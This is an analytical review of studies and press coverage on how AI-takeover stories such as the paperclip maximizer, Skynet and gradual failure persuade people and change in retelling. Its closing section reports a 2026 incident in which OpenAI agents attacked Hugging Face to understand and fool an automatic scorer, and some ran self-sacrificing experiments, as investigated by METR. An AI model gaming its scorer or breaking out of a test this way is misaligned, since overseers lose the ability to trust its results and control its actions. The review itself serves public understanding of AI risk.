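Psychologists who study fiction call absorption in a story "narrative transportation", and many expect an absorbed reader to argue less with its message. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested stories that people wrote about their own lives with an AI's help. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to American science funding, and participants imagined waiting 14 months to see a specialist. The other, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their day. For comparison, some participants read an expert's story about the same issue, and others used the AI to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

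People who wrote their own story felt closer to the risk than those who read the expert's story, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. A gap of 0.36 means that the average writer felt closer to the risk than roughly 64% of the readers did. The effect on support for policies was much less consistent, at 0.16 standard deviations for science funding and 0.54 for satellites. Compared with people who did the unrelated writing, those who wrote a story supported science funding by only 0.10 standard deviations more, a difference that could easily be chance.

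Absorption seems to have added little. People who felt more absorbed tended to support the policies more, but writing a personal story increased absorption only to the extent that it made the risk feel closer. This part of the analysis is tentative, because Ashkinaze and colleagues could randomly assign the tasks but not the feelings. The expert's story about science funding also described a girl cured of cancer, so being less personal wasn't its only difference from the participants' stories.

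The experiments suggest that a takeover story might work better if readers could see their own jobs or families in it, which would favour stories of gradual takeover. But a long wait for a doctor is an ordinary misfortune, and nobody knows whether putting readers into a story about the end of the world would make it feel closer or more ridiculous.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an experiment that Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis. In the experiment, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one short text about a risk such as biased face recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. Half of the texts described one victim and the others gave statistics. All the texts increased concern, but those about a victim increased it significantly more. Readers also rated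 the victims' stories as more vivid, which explained the difference in the researchers' analysis.

The post doesn't give the size of the difference, and in a sample that large even a small one can be statistically significant. The analysis also can't establish that vividness caused the concern. Readers who felt sorry for a victim may have called the story vivid for that reason, and a story about a person differs from a set of statistics in many ways besides vividness. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether vividness persuades people by itself, partly because it is hard to change how vivid a text is without changing anything else. Still, the most persuasive text, about the victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, was the only one set in the future, so a story can persuade people even if it hasn't happened, at least if the weapon is of a familiar kind.

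The post also suggests replacing a well-known example from the field, in which someone asks an AI for a copy of a strawberry that is identical down to its cells, with an easier one, in which AI workers earn money and rent computers until there are billions of them. The experiment tested neither example. A commenter pointed out that the strawberry was meant to illustrate a difficult technical problem, not to increase concern. It may do that well even if it frightens nobody. The commenter added that concern is a poor target unless people also learn something true.

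### Extinction headlines and present harms

Three much larger experiments on AI messages tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran them between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in total, and reported them in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants in the first and third experiments were American, and half of those in the second were British. They saw five headlines with short introductions about extinction, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed mainly in content.

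The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings, compared with no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, a few will look significant by chance, so they adjusted their results for this.

| What people rated | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 (not significant) |
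| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Impact of present harms if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

If the headlines had distracted people, the last three rows would show clear falls. The only fall is in the second study's ratings of impact, and it didn't reappear in the larger third study. A calculation from the third study's p-value suggests that a real fall of more than about 0.2 points on that ten-point scale is unlikely. The headlines did make people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, but only by about a quarter of a point, and everybody still considered present harms more likely.

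This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't immediately make a person care less about bias or lost jobs. It is much weaker evidence about newspapers and governments, which have limited space, money and staff. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a humanities scholar observes that vivid thought experiments make some dangers very easy to talk about, though these aren't necessarily the greatest ones. An editor could choose an extinction story because it is easy to talk about, without caring any less about bias.

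Wei Dai's worry remains untested too, because Hoes and Gilardi put all the catastrophic risks together.

### Is extinction a poor basis for a movement?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should mostly stop trying to mobilise the public with talk of extinction. They take the danger seriously themselves, and their argument is about strategy:

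1. Governments will regulate AI properly only if enough voters treat it as a priority.
2. Talk of extinction doesn't make voters do so, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.
3. Messages about jobs and children work better.
4. Rules that deal with those concerns, such as safety tests before release and independent audits, would also help to prevent a catastrophe.
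5. So campaigners should begin with jobs and children.

The evidence for the three psychological barriers in step 2 is thin. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that it comes from research on other topics and that they have no direct experimental evidence about AI.

The claim about death relies on terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of their own death defend themselves by clinging to their existing beliefs. But the paper's own examples don't fit the theory well. Trippenbach and colleagues say that news of teenagers' suicides after conversations with chatbots engaged the public strongly. They also count *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as a success. They explain its success by saying that nuclear war didn't seem remote in 1983, because people knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. That may be right, but the film was about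 death, so the obstacle would then be unfamiliarity.

They cite research on the "self-reference effect" as evidence that unfamiliarity is a barrier, and give the example of swarms of nanomachines taking people apart. That research found that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves, which doesn't show that they dismiss dangers they can't relate to. The experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues are better evidence of this barrier, although they appeared later and weren't about AI risk.

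Many experiments have found that people underestimate exponential growth, which could explain why the speed of events in *AI 2027* feels unrealistic. But readers could also doubt the scenario because they think the growth will stop. Nobody has shown that people who understand exponential growth better are more easily persuaded by the scenario.

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about extinction did worst overall.

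This method ranks messages well because people can't call everything important. But one message must come last even if all of them would move people, and without a control group there is no way to tell whether the extinction messages had no effect, a small one or a harmful one. The abstract's claim that extinction was the weakest theme "across all demographics" is also slightly exaggerated, since it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. People are also poor judges of what they will do. Participants in the focus groups cared about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

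The mental health theme scored badly largely because of one message, a one-sentence story: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." The subject seemed to matter more than the style. This was only one sentence, though, and others on the same theme might have done better.

Opinion polls support Trippenbach and colleagues more strongly than the psychology does. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct. Only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters expected extinction without ranking AI that highly. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined why people rejected the statement, which says that preventing extinction from AI should be a global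 priority. The most common reason, given by 36% of them, was that other things mattered more, especially climate change.

Many people who hear that AI could cause extinction therefore neither laugh at the idea nor act on it. A more plausible story wouldn't help much with someone who already believes the conclusion. But the 6% covers every reason for caring about AI, including jobs and children, so the poll doesn't show that a campaign about jobs or children would do better.

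Step 4 is the most speculative. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that politicians might respond only with age limits for chatbots. Even a serious safety test could miss the relevant risk, because testing whether a chatbot harms lonely teenagers won't show whether it would resist being switched off.

### Do implausible stories backfire?

Nobody seems to have run an experiment that compares the paperclip, nanotechnology and Terminator stories with one another, or one that compares a sudden takeover with a gradual one. Anyone who claims that a particular story has helped or damaged the cause is relying on anecdotes or on studies of something else.

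On average, Hoes and Gilardi's headlines made people take extinction more seriously, which counts against the simplest kind of backfire, where talk of extinction has the reverse effect. But the result may not extend to stories about nanomachines, because the headlines were sober and in the style of a serious newspaper. Young and Carpenter found that the phrase "killer robots" made little difference, but they were studying weapons that people already thought possible.

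Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) bears more directly on plausibility. The research firm played messages about AI to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, and recorded their reactions as they listened. In July the script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to support its warning of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August the firm replaced the citations with an account of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

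The August groups also brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other films, apparently without becoming more sceptical. They may have been prompted by the new script, which included an acknowledgement that the danger sounded like Hollywood. Surveys of film audiences also suggest that people who think of the films don't necessarily dismiss the risk.

But the firm didn't assign people to the scripts at random. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, and the report doesn't give the number of participants. The improvement could have come from those other changes, from different participants or from a month of alarming news. The result is a good reason to run a proper experiment on whether a true incident makes a later, stranger story more believable. It also shows how a true story can persuade people of more than it supports, since the attack on Hugging Face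 is evidence that agents can escape from a test, not that they could defeat humanity.

Other studies look at people who hear a fuller argument. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that asked people before and after a Harvard book talk in March 2026 how great they thought the risk was and how much priority it deserved. The survey can show whether the audience's answers changed that evening, but it is weak evidence about the general public because people choose whether to attend such a talk. Showing that the arguments caused any change would require a comparison group that heard a different talk.

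Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, had people read a short explanation of catastrophic risk, which took them about three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79% said they had become more concerned. Asking people whether a text has changed their minds is an especially weak test, because many will guess what the researcher hopes to hear. Answers given straight after reading also don't show what people will believe a month later.

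### An experiment that would answer the question

None of these studies shows whether people understood the intended lesson of a story or trusted its teller less afterwards. Concern is a poor measure of understanding, which can be patchy even among specialists. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The least worried tended to know the least about such ideas. They may have been unworried because nobody had explained the argument to them, or may never have looked into it because they weren't worried. Only about one in ten of the experts Field wrote to replied, so the 63% is a rough figure.

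A better experiment would randomly give people one of six texts, all of the same length and apparently by the same author:

- the paperclip maximizer
- the "diamondoid bacteria"
- a military network like Skynet that resists being switched off
- Christiano's police system, which learns to suppress complaints
- the takeover argument without any story
- an article about something else

These stories differ in so many ways that a comparison would show which one works best without explaining why. To test plausibility separately, researchers could split the nanotechnology group and give half of it a version in which the AI uses a virus and nothing else changes. Everyone would then answer questions like these:

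| What to measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Understanding | An AI's only goal is to forecast the weather, and its owners plan to switch it off tomorrow. Does it have a reason to prevent this? What is the reason? |
| Literal reading | Does the author expect an AI to do what the story describes? |
| Belief | In how many of 100 possible futures does AI take control? In how many of those does it happen as in the story? |
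| Credibility | How much would you trust this author on another subject, such as the safety of driverless cars? |
| Action | Would you like to give part of your payment for this survey to a group that campaigns on AI? |

Someone who answers the first question by saying the AI can't forecast the weather while it is off has understood instrumental convergence, even if they think the danger is tiny. If they say the AI would be angry or afraid, they have learned something else from the story. The police story teaches a different lesson, about targets that are easy to measure, so it would need its own question, perhaps about a hospital that rewards an AI for reducing the number of recorded infections.

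A month later, the researchers would contact everyone again. Half would first read a short, funny article mocking the story they had been given, and then everyone would answer the same questions. This would show how much of the effect had lasted and whether ridicule weakens some stories more than others. A story might raise concern a lot on the first day, but once someone had made fun of it, readers might lose so much trust in its author that the story did more harm than good.

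The experiment would be large but affordable. Researchers would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between two groups. With six groups, and allowing for a quarter of the participants to drop out within the month, they would have to recruit about 5,600 people, roughly half as many as Hoes and Gilardi did. For comparisons within a group, such as between the nanomachines and the virus, they would have only 350 people on each side and could reliably detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations.

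The test would still be artificial, because people who are paid to read a text will usually finish it, whereas most people come across the paperclip maximizer in a joke or a headline. Legislators and AI researchers may also react differently from the public, and it would be hard to recruit enough of them.

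## Which illustrations survive retelling

Few people have read Bostrom's conference paper or *AGI Ruin*. Most know the paperclip maximizer and the nanomachines from an article, a friend or a joke, and everyone who passes on such a story changes it a little. There are three separate tests of whether a story has survived this:

- People remember the image, such as a machine that turns everything into paperclips.
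- The lesson is still attached, so people who remember the image can explain roughly why its author came up with it.
- The lesson stands when a critic attacks the details.

The frog in slowly heated water, which Kasirzadeh borrowed, passes all three. Nearly everybody has heard of it and knows that it stands for a danger that grows too slowly to notice. Real frogs tend to escape, but that doesn't show that people react well to slow dangers, because nobody's belief that people react badly came from research on frogs. Passing the third test means that a critic has to argue against the lesson itself, which may still be false.

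### What people change

In experiments he described in *Remembering* (1932), the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had one person read a story and write it out from memory, the next person do the same with that version, and so on down a chain. His best-known story was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American tale that was strange to his English participants. According to *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* (Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues, 2024), the tale became shorter and easier to follow as people passed it on. One participant turned the ghosts into a tribe called "Ghosts", which made the story more sensible but lost its point. Once the story had reached a conventional form, it changed much less.

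Bartlett deliberately chose strange material, so an ordinary story would probably change less. Ost and Costall argue in *Misremembering Bartlett* that textbooks, and sometimes Bartlett himself, exaggerated his findings. His theory implies that people reshape material that doesn't fit what they already know, but can pass on familiar material fairly accurately. He also admitted that writing out a story alone is very different from telling it to listeners.

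A later experiment with lists of words, *Bartlett revisited*, found a similar pattern. As a list passed from person to person, the original words dropped out, but wrongly added words that fit the list, as "sleep" fits with "bed" and "pillow", held steady.

In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) applied the method to a warning. They set up 15 chains of about ten people to discuss triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles with differing views of triclosan, then discussed it freely with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on.

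In one typical chain, the first conversation included 30 separate pieces of information. Only three reached the last conversation, all distorted, along with two that people had added on the way. The chains also became less alike. In the first conversations, 53% of what one chain discussed was missing from another, and by the tenth, 87% was missing. One chain came to focus on Greenpeace protests and another on breastfeeding.

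Alarm survived retelling better than reassurance. On the curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to their data, the tenth conversation had about 24% as many negative statements as the first, but only 11% as many positive ones. People's judgement of the danger moved towards the tone of what they heard. They also adjusted the message to suit their views, though this link was weak. In a computer simulation based on these results, a message that passed through enough like-minded people ended up reflecting their initial beliefs, whatever it had said originally. That might help explain why the same paperclip story can be a grave warning in one group and a joke in another.

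Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, tested whether reading the original source makes retellings more accurate and less negative. They ran seven chains about nuclear energy and seven about food additives, which people dread less, all starting from articles with equal numbers of positive and negative statements. Only the messages about nuclear energy became significantly more negative along the chain. At the sixth position, one person read just the previous message, while another also read the original articles. Seeing the articles reduced the share of distorted statements from 61% to 20%, but it didn't make the messages about nuclear energy significantly less negative. With only seven chains on that topic, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Still, it suggests that sending people back to Bostrom's paper might correct their facts without making their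 retellings less negative.

Breithaupt and colleagues found that the mood of a story can last even when people invent freely. They analysed 116 short stories that people retold in chains of three. At each step, 55 to 60% of the words and concepts were new, yet readers' ratings of the emotions stayed very stable. In one story, an old man bores his neighbours with politics while his wife is away looking after a grandchild. By the third retelling, the wife stays away because she and her husband fight about politics. ChatGPT's versions of the same stories changed little after the first retelling. If more people learn about takeover stories from chatbots, a standard version could spread along with its mistakes.

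Unlike Bartlett's participants, journalists can look up the original. But the experiments suggest that journalists will probably still replace unfamiliar steps and fill gaps with something familiar, and that their versions will probably keep the alarm longer than the reasons for it.

### Playing the paperclip maximizer

Bostrom never explains in his first version how the AI came to want paperclips, and Frank Lantz's computer game *Universal Paperclips* (2017) leaves this open too. According to Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk*, the player starts by clicking a button that makes one paperclip at a time, then uses the money from selling them to automate the work. An AI program learns to dominate the stock market, which brings in money much faster than selling paperclips. Later the player releases "HypnoDrones", which advertise by some unexplained method and put the whole world under the AI's control.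 Self-copying probes then carry the work into space.

The game adds a stock market and hypnosis to the story, but it preserves instrumental convergence better than most written versions do. Players want money only because it buys machines, and Rhizome's reviewer had to learn to stop treating wealth as the goal. The reviewer's friend sent late-night messages, one announcing "I can cure cancer soon" and another predicting that everything would be over once the drones were out. Curing cancer in the game is a way to win people's trust, so the friend was behaving like Bostrom's pi-calculating AI, which helps people as long as doing so serves its purpose.

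The reviewer ends with a familiar objection, asking how likely it is that such a sophisticated AI would still be unable to interpret its creators' intentions. The game illustrates the reply, which is that an AI could understand those intentions and still not act on them. Players who finish the game know that people don't want to become paperclips, but they carry on because the game rewards paperclips. They also know that nobody is getting hurt, so their behavior isn't evidence for the reply. The reviewer took a different lesson from Bostrom's thought experiment, calling it "a horror story about accumulation".

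### Paperclips in the press

Newspapers returned to the paperclip story in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had put human extinction in the headlines. Gulf News used it to explain that an AI could kill people without malice, because they were in the way of its goal. That was one of Bostrom's points. But in this version someone has told the AI to make as many paperclips as possible, an order that doesn't appear in his 2003 paper.

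Gulf News then quotes Bostrom on a "false utopia" that lacks something essential to human flourishing, as if the paperclip example illustrated this. In the paper, he was describing the subtler mistake of choosing a future that looks good to the people who choose it. A planet covered in paperclip factories would not look like a utopia to anyone, so the article has merged two different failures even though it quotes the original.

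In The Irish Times, the writer Mark O'Connell retold the paperclip maximizer with a stationery company that instructs an AI to maximise production. He called the thought experiment "deliberately absurd" and fairly explained its lesson, that even trivial instructions could lead to disaster if an AI's goals are wrong. He doesn't believe that claim, but he thinks the scenario works as a metaphor for capitalism, much as Chiang does.

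Anthropic owes O'Connell several thousand dollars from a legal settlement over books it used to train its models. He also jokes that annihilating all life on Earth to avoid paying him would be a classic paperclip maximiser scenario. The joke gets the idea right, because the goal is petty and everyone's death is a side effect. Somebody can evidently remember the image and understand its lesson without accepting that lesson.

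Singal's newsletter article *Will AI Kill You?* leaves out the factory and the order. In his version, the machine turns the universe into paperclips but has nothing "against" the people it uses as material. This is the shortest of the three versions and the closest to Bostrom's.

Gulf News and O'Connell include the careless order to the AI, and Gulf News and Singal stress that the AI has no malice. None of these retellings includes the lesson Yudkowsky says he intended, that training could leave an AI with a goal nobody chose. Bartlett would probably have expected this, because readers already know stories about wishes granted too literally, but few know one about a goal that emerges from training.

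### The other four

Nanomachines are disappearing from press coverage of AI takeover. Gulf News's list of some of the most widely discussed scenarios includes nuclear war, engineered disease, paperclips and AI agents taking over the internet, but not nanotechnology. The economist Noah Smith complains in his newsletter, Noahpinion, that AI researchers don't think very hard about how an AI would kill everyone, even though many people want "an actual plausible path". In his scenario, an angry teenager uses a superintelligent AI to obtain a deadly virus from a laboratory.

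The outline is still Yudkowsky's, since somebody orders something lethal from a laboratory. Using a virus instead of nanomachines makes the story more believable, but putting a teenager in the AI's place changes the lesson, because an AI that helps him is doing what its user wants. Smith adds that a swarm of agents might do the same on its own, perhaps to cheat on a test. Many biologists doubt that even a superintelligence could design such a virus without much better data, and Smith urges readers to ignore them because experts keep underestimating AI. That is a reason to be less sure that the biologists are right, but it isn't evidence that the virus would work.

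Jerry Kaplan, the Stanford teacher who compared extinction by AI to an alien landing, says in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026) that the public is learning to fear systems that will "come alive and realise they're being exploited and rise up". He calls this "complete and absolute nonsense". His description closely resembles the *Terminator* plot, but Skynet is not exploited, and rebellion against exploitation is closer to the story of Čapek's robot workers of 1920. The two images seem to have merged. Singal mentions "Skynet-style direct conflict" only to contrast it with what Yudkowsky and Soares mostly describe. People on both sides therefore remember Skynet, but neither Kaplan nor Singal uses it to explain why a machine might resist being switched off.

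The lesson of *Slaughterbots* survives in discussions of weapons but is lost when people use the film to illustrate AI takeover, because its drones obey their owners.

Gradual failure isn't in Gulf News's list either, perhaps because it is undramatic. But something close to its lesson survives in O'Connell's article, which doesn't use the name and borrows the image of the paperclip maximizer instead. Near the end, he describes an industry that makes whole fields of human work obsolete and crushes democracy under disinformation and inequality because there is money to be made, and then adds, "There are paper clips to produce."

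The verdicts in this table are this reference's own judgement, based on a small number of retellings and not on a survey:

| Story | Do people remember the image? | Is the lesson still attached? | Does the lesson stand when critics attack the details? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximizer | Yes, very well | Partly. The absence of malice usually survives, but the goal that nobody chose rarely does | Yes for the absence of malice, much less for the careless order |
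| Nanotechnology | Less and less | Partly. The sudden attack survives, but now usually with a virus | Not as a lower bound. The general claim needs other support |
| The Terminator | Yes, very well | Rarely. People remember hatred or consciousness instead of the off switch | Yes, if somebody first separates it from the film |
| *Slaughterbots* | Fairly well | Yes in debates about weapons, no in debates about takeover | Partly. Cheap drones have spread, but the film's attacks haven't happened |
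| Gradual failure | Hardly, because there is little to picture | Mostly, among the few who know the stories | Yes for the early steps, less for the endings |

The paperclip maximizer does best overall, although its best-known version has the weaker lesson. People remember Skynet from the *Terminator* films but take the wrong lesson from it, so advocates would need to attach the right one. The stories of gradual failure already have the right lesson, but advocates would need to find an image for them that is as easy to remember as Skynet.

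### Midas and the monkey's paw

Writers on AI have also used much older stories about wishes. King Midas asks a god to make everything he touches turn to gold, and then finds that he can't eat. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell calls the danger of giving a machine the wrong objective the "King Midas problem". In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, used W. W. Jacobs's 1902 horror story "The Monkey's Paw" to warn about machines that do exactly what we ask. In the story, a couple use a magic paw to wish for £200, and receive it as compensation after factory machinery kills their son.

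The story of Midas has survived many retellings. In Ovid's version, Midas has no daughter. Nathaniel Hawthorne added one in the 1850s, a little girl who turns to gold, and many people now think of her as the point of the story. Adding her made the lesson stronger, whereas adding the stationery company to the paperclip story makes it sound more like an ordinary business mistake.

These stories appear to attract much less mockery than the paperclips do, though nobody seems to have counted. One likely reason is that nobody thinks Russell believes the Midas story. A machine in a factory sounds like something an engineer might build, so readers wonder whether Bostrom is predicting it, and laugh if they decide he is. Ost and Costall's reading of Bartlett suggests another reason. Most readers have known the plot since childhood, so they don't have to make sense of it while learning the lesson.

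The stories of Midas and the monkey's paw also make a weaker point. They warn us to be careful what we wish for, which hardly anyone disputes. Midas doesn't resist help and the paw doesn't seek power, so neither story illustrates an AI that would do these things. When Russell argued that a robot would have a reason to disable its off switch, LeCun and Zador firmly disagreed, although he hadn't mentioned paperclips. Much of the mockery is probably aimed at the conclusion rather than the image. If so, a more respectable image won't prevent it.

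Both stories are limited as explanations of AI takeover. They are about requests carried out too literally, which is the part of the paperclip story that language models have made less convincing. In Jacobs's story, a holy man put a spell on the paw to show that people who interfere with fate will regret it, so a reader may again suspect malice. Ovid's god lets Midas wash off his gift in a river, but people who fear a takeover believe it might be impossible to undo. The Midas story is a good introduction to the problem of choosing goals, but it gives no reason to expect a machine to seek control.

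### The attack on Hugging Face

Coxon says in a Gulf News article that specific scenarios are "very difficult to convey". The same article quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on an OpenAI advisory council, who thinks the arguments for such scenarios are "sci-fi". The two comments show why the danger is hard to explain. If Coxon gives no details, people like Smith's readers will ask how it could happen, and if he gives them, people like Guerrero-Saade may find them childish. Someone can have a good scenario and be unable to explain it briefly, so a sceptic would be too quick to take Coxon's remark as an admission that none exists. But the remark doesn't show that he has one either.

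Advocates can avoid part of this difficulty by describing something that has happened. The obvious candidate is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. OpenAI let investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, examine what the agents had written. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers, so that they could get a passing score on tasks that were often impossible. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", although they tried hard to fool the scorer.

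These conclusions are fairly tentative. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, had over a thousand very long records to read, and left much of the analysis to AI tools they describe as often unreliable. They also inferred what the agents wanted from what the agents wrote.

Accounts of real events also change as people retell them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* relays an account from OpenAI in which the agents broke in "to steal solutions". That motive, familiar from students who cheat, is easier to remember than the more accurate one, which is that the agents were trying to understand a scorer. If Bartlett's results are any guide, people will remember the simpler motive longer.

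Singal picks out a different detail, a message in which one agent asks whether another will accept "permadeath", and cites it as evidence of "self-sacrifice" within the swarm. According to Wijk and colleagues, some agents did risk failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to gather information for the others. This is remarkable, but the "death" was the end of a test run. Readers will probably remember the word and forget what it referred to.

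Among believers, Singal calls the incident a clear example of the paperclip problem with much lower stakes, because the agents pursued their task single-mindedly and didn't let the law stop them. Smith suggests that it may be one reason Coxon's warning attracted so much attention, and notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited it as a reason to slow AI development.

Singal's comparison is fair in that the agents acted without malice and sought means that nobody had asked them to seek. But a passing score is a limited goal, unlike making as many paperclips as possible. The sacrifices also fit poorly with the popular picture of a machine that clings to its own survival. They are compatible with instrumental convergence, which predicts that an agent will try to survive only when this helps it achieve its goal. Some agents here seem to have judged that giving up their own run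 would help more.

Sceptics don't deny that the attack happened. Kaplan blames negligent testing, and Breakthrough Journal attributes it to training that rewarded cheating. The incident therefore does better than any of the invented stories on the third test. Nobody can dismiss it as physically impossible or as something from a film, so critics have to argue about its causes and how much we can infer from it.

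The Hugging Face attack hasn't replaced the invented stories. Gulf News, O'Connell, Singal and Smith all mention paperclips, but only Singal and Smith mention the attack. Four articles are too few to establish a trend, especially since three were included because they retell the paperclip story. But Singal's article suggests why writers might keep both. He uses the paperclips to explain what kind of failure he means, and the attack to show that something similar can happen.

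A real event is also tied to its circumstances. If OpenAI repairs the faults that made this attack possible, people may regard it as a problem that engineers have solved. The story of Midas has no technical fault to repair, so teachers will still be using it when people no longer recognize the names of this year's companies. Coxon also wanted to explain how AI could end humanity, and the attack can illustrate only the beginning of that explanation because it ended with a damaged website and an embarrassed company.
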